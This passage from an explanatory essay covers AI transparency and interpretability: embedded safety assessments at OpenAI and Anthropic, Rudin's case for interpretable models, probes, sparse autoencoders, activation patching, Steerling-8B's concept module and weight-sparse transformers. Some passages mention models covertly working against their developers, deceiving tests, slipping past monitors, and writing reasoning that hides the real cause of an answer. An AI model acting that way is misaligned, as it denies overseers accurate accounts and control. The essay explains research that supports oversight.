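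The public knows the result, that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, but has to trust METR for most of the reasons. But METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can tell which conclusions they have to take on trust.

OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they can see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*,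 Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

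Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that private disclosure alone can't create the trust that public transparency does. A small team with deep access may well find more dangerous faults than a large public with little access. But such a confidential audit, like others, does little for someone harmed by a single answer.

### What remains after disclosure

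Publishing everything about a language model wouldn't make it readable. Just looking at eight billion weights, at one a second, would take about 250 years. But open weights let researchers experiment by recording the numbers inside the model while it runs, changing some of them and seeing what happens, whereas customers of a closed model can only vary the text they send.

The developers have better equipment than those researchers but are in the same position. OpenAI has every weight of its own models, yet Goodfire's task is to analyse what goes on inside them, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results), including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Neither job would make sense if full access to a model were enough to understand it.

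### Which premises survive

Rudin's argument starts from a premise about accuracy that doesn't carry over to writing text. A re-arrest model chooses between two answers. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different 200-token answers, and nobody knows of a points table or short list of rules that can pick out a good one. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate language, where the Rashomon argument helps little.

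Rudin told AIhub in August 2026 that it isn't clear what "interpretable" means for a language model. A language model can't be interpretable in one of Lipton's senses, because no person could simulate its billions of calculations. A decomposable model, with parts that each make sense, is a more realistic aim, and most current research pursues some version of it.

Rudin's premise that an interpretable model can match a black box in accuracy depends on the task, and people can use a language model for a task that doesn't need one. For example, a court could type a defendant's age and criminal record into a chatbot and ask for the risk of re-arrest. Those facts fit in a table, and a few rules already predict re-arrest about as well as a random forest does. Rudin's argument against the black box is therefore as strong here as it was against COMPAS, and the court would need evidence that the chatbot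 predicts better than the rules.

Rudin's argument is harder to apply to free text. A parole board might want to consider letters from a prisoner's employer. It could use a language model to pull out specific facts, such as a job offer. A member of staff could then check these against the letters and enter them in a points table. Rudin accepts black boxes when a person can verify the output, and these outputs would be easy to verify. But the board would ignore anything in the letters that doesn't fit the table's columns.

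Rudin's other premises hold up better, with one partial exception. She argued that people can't easily combine a black box's prediction with facts outside its database. A chatbot has no fixed list of inputs, so a doctor can type in the extra fact. The doctor still can't tell how much difference the fact made, or whether the model should have given it more weight.

Rudin's doubts about explanations still fully apply. An explanation simple enough to read will leave out most of what a language model computes, and developers who rely on one still have to troubleshoot both the model and the explanation. But without the premise that an interpretable model can be as accurate as a black box, Rudin's argument offers no alternative to the black box. It is still a reason not to treat an explanation as proof, to test the outputs, and to look for better designs.

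### Explaining a model after training

A language model turns each token it reads into a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which it revises layer by layer. The last hidden state determines the scores for the next token. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes built-in from post-hoc interpretability by whether the parts that people can read are used to compute the output, so that changing them changes the result.

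Researchers build a probe by collecting a model's hidden states from thousands of texts and training a small classifier to predict some property from them, such as whether the writer is a woman. The probe is not part of the computation that produces the model's output. If the classifier is 95% accurate, the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which probes recovered information with high accuracy even from randomised representations.

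A sparse autoencoder is more ambitious. It is a second network that tries to rewrite each hidden state *h* as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and one common way to train it is to minimise

$$\left\| h-\sum_i a_i d_i \right\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |a_i|$$

where *dᵢ* is a feature's list of numbers, *aᵢ* is how strongly the feature is active and λ is the price of activity. The form is close to Rudin's own recipe of error plus a penalty for complexity. The difference is what it applies to. Rudin constrains the model that makes the decision, while a sparse autoencoder produces a readable approximation of numbers inside a model that nobody constrained.

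Researchers have found striking features this way, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. But a sparse autoencoder copies the model's activations imperfectly, and its features can vary between training runs. Madsen and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features, and in which random versions did as well as trained ones on some standard tests. Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which builds an alternative, so they have an interest in reporting these failures. Gao and colleagues, university researchers who reviewed the field, similarly object that probes show only correlation and that sparse autoencoders only approximate.

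Written reasoning fits the definition of a post-hoc explanation less neatly, because the model itself produces it, usually before the answer, and the later tokens depend on it. Madsen and colleagues nevertheless group it with post-hoc methods because training doesn't tie the meaning of the words to the calculation behind the answer. A model could settle on an answer because of a hint in the question, then write a plausible argument that never mentions the hint. The written argument therefore may or may not be why the model gave its answer. One of the claims Apollo will test at OpenAI is that the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert the company's safeguards would be detectable.

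Researchers get firmer evidence when they intervene on the model. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Researchers run the second sentence again, but replace one hidden state with the matching one from the first sentence. If the answer changes to "Paris", the substituted state carried information that the model used. This tests the model itself rather than a surrogate, as a bank does when it removes an applicant's debt and runs its model again.

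Such results are hard to combine into an account of the whole model. A model with 32 layers that reads a 100-token sentence has 3,200 hidden states to swap, or about five million pairs, and the findings apply only to that sentence. Gao and colleagues accept that interventions are more faithful locally but also find them hard to combine. Madsen and colleagues add that an intervention can put a model into a state it never encountered in training, and its reaction may then show little about how it normally works.

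### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs tried to build the explanation into its eight-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, from the start. The model is the most direct test so far of whether Rudin's approach can extend to language. The Guide Labs team includes Julius Adebayo, who led the 2018 sanity checks on saliency maps.

The first step was to label the training text. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and the team grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, ranging from broad topics such as sports to technical methods and tones of voice. A smaller network then labelled the whole training collection of about 11 billion passages.

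The second step was a layer, called the concept module, between the last hidden state and the scores. It splits the hidden state into labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. Because the scores are a linear function of the hidden state, the score of any token *y* splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)+\sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y)+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Here *kᵢ* is the strength of labelled concept *i*, from 0 to 1, and *Kᵢ* is that concept's list of numbers. *Wᵧ* is the list for the token, and the product *Kᵢ* · *Wᵧ* is how much the concept would add to the token's score at full strength. The unlabelled concepts, *u* and *U*, work the same way, and ε is the remainder. Suppose the model is about to write "goal" in a match report:

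| **Part** | **Strength** | **Effect at full strength** | **Contribution** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football (labelled) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Business planning (labelled) | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| All unlabelled concepts | – | – | 0.7 |
| Remainder | – | – | 0.2 |
| **Score of "goal"** | | | **3.0** |

If a developer sets "football" to zero and holds everything else fixed, the score drops to exactly 1.2. A probe can't guarantee such an exact result. Developers can also steer the model by adding a concept's list of numbers to the hidden states to bring the concept into the text, or subtracting the list to keep the concept out.

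The unlabelled concepts are there to improve performance. Earlier designs, called concept bottlenecks, based every prediction on labelled concepts alone and could lose any information the labels didn't cover. Gao and colleagues say later versions with a side channel gain capability by letting the explanation match the model less closely.

Steerling is also trained differently from most language models. It learns to restore tokens that the training software has replaced with a mask, rather than always predicting the next token, so it has a learned representation of a missing word. The team uses integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline to find which words in a question mattered. Other models would need a baseline that was absent from their training. The mask only partly solves this problem, because the method averages over blends of mask and word, which were also absent from Steerling's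 training.

A third tool finds training passages that resemble an answer and gives their sources. Madsen and colleagues call this similarity rather than influence, because the model may not have learned the answer from the passage most like it. Users can still see the kind of text the model learned from, which most developers in the transparency index don't let them do.

### The cost of the concept layer

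Guide Labs measured the concept module's effect on performance by training models with and without it, using amounts of computing power that spanned a factor of about a thousand. The tests covered both ordinary next-token models and models that fill in masked tokens. The module made performance slightly worse, but the gap stayed about the same as the models grew. The module makes up 4% of Steerling's parameters, and the team calculates that the share would fall below 1% in the largest models.

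The full model then came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That gap doesn't show how much interpretability reduces performance, because the models differed in other ways. Steerling had less training and a different way of generating text, and either could have lowered its scores. A better design could also have raised them, hiding some of the loss from interpretability. The paired experiments are more informative because they changed only the concept module.

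They are also the best evidence yet against the belief that a more readable language model must fall further behind as it grows. But they don't reach the size of the leading models, so a constant penalty at that size is an extrapolation. The more readable language models are also still much less readable than a points table.

### What an exact sum leaves open

The sum in the table is always exact because the remainder is defined as whatever the labelled and unlabelled concepts don't account for. Anyone could take an ordinary language model, attach random labels to random directions in its hidden state, call the rest a remainder and get an equally exact sum. Madsen and colleagues write that the split would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous" if the remainder were dominant.

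Steerling's developers discourage the model from relying on the remainder, partly by randomly dropping it during training. They report that larger models relied on it less. But even when the remainder is small, a prediction that depends mainly on unlabelled concepts is no easier to put into words, and Steerling has far more of these than labelled ones. The useful figure for any given answer is the share that comes from labelled concepts.

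Guide Labs also tested with people whether its labels match their concepts. Nine annotators looked at the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts, without seeing the label. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and mostly noise in 17%. In a second round, people rated from 1 to 5 how well different names fitted the words for 34 concepts. The automatic labels averaged 3.98 and labels written by other people 3.50, while names borrowed from similar concepts got 2.72 or less.

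So the names are about as good as a person would choose. But the words came from the labelled training text, and the study didn't test what affects the trained model's own "football" number. That number could carry extra information, which researchers call concept leakage. In the team's example, a variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender. The sum would then show that variable's exact effect under a misleading label. If an employer used the model to rank job applications, the "sports" variable might lower a woman's ranking because of her sex. Rudin worried about explanations that mention race when the model uses only age and criminal record. Leakage can cause the reverse problem, where a model discriminates through a variable with an innocent label.

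The training labels allow such errors because they show that a concept such as football appears somewhere in a passage, but not which words express it. The model combines its estimates for the individual tokens into a chance that the concept appears at least once. If it gives each of 20 masked tokens a strength of only 0.1, the combined chance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. That would be a fairly good match for a passage labelled "football", even though no single token has a high strength. The labels also come from another neural network, whose mistakes Steerling can learn.

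Even with perfect labels, the sum explains only the last step. The table shows that "football" had a strength of 0.9 but not how the model arrived at that number. Many layers of ordinary neural network produce it, much as they produce the similarity scores in Rudin's bird classifier. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the entire model is understandable. In Rudin's terms, the model is at best partially interpretable.

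The last step is also too long to read in full. An answer of 500 tokens involves nearly 17 million contributions from labelled concepts alone, so people see a ranked list of the largest. A developer can use this list to look for an unwanted topic, but a person who wants to contest a decision can't tell from it whether the thousands of small contributions it omits add up to something important.

### Following the steps

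In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small language models called weight-sparse transformers, in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. They wanted to make the intermediate steps traceable, which Steerling does not do.

One of their tasks was to close a quotation in Python code, where text that opens with a single quotation mark must end with a single one, and likewise for double marks. In the sparse model, one unit detects a quotation mark and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, then copies the opening mark's type to the end, where the model predicts the matching mark. A person can trace the whole process from input to output and check it by switching off the connections involved.

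Each design makes a different part of the model readable. Steerling labels a layer near the output and covers every answer the model gives, while the sparse models show the full calculation for a few narrow tasks. To find each of those calculations, researchers had to cut away the parts of the trained network that the task didn't need. A model that handles quotation marks with a short calculation may also need a much longer one to answer a question about a patient's symptoms.

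The effect on performance also differs. Guide Labs found a small, steady loss, but in OpenAI's experiments, making the weights sparser reduced what a model of a given size could do. Larger sparse models improved the balance between capability and interpretability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Steerling has around a hundred times as many parameters or more, and its interpretable part comes only after the model has used nearly all of them.
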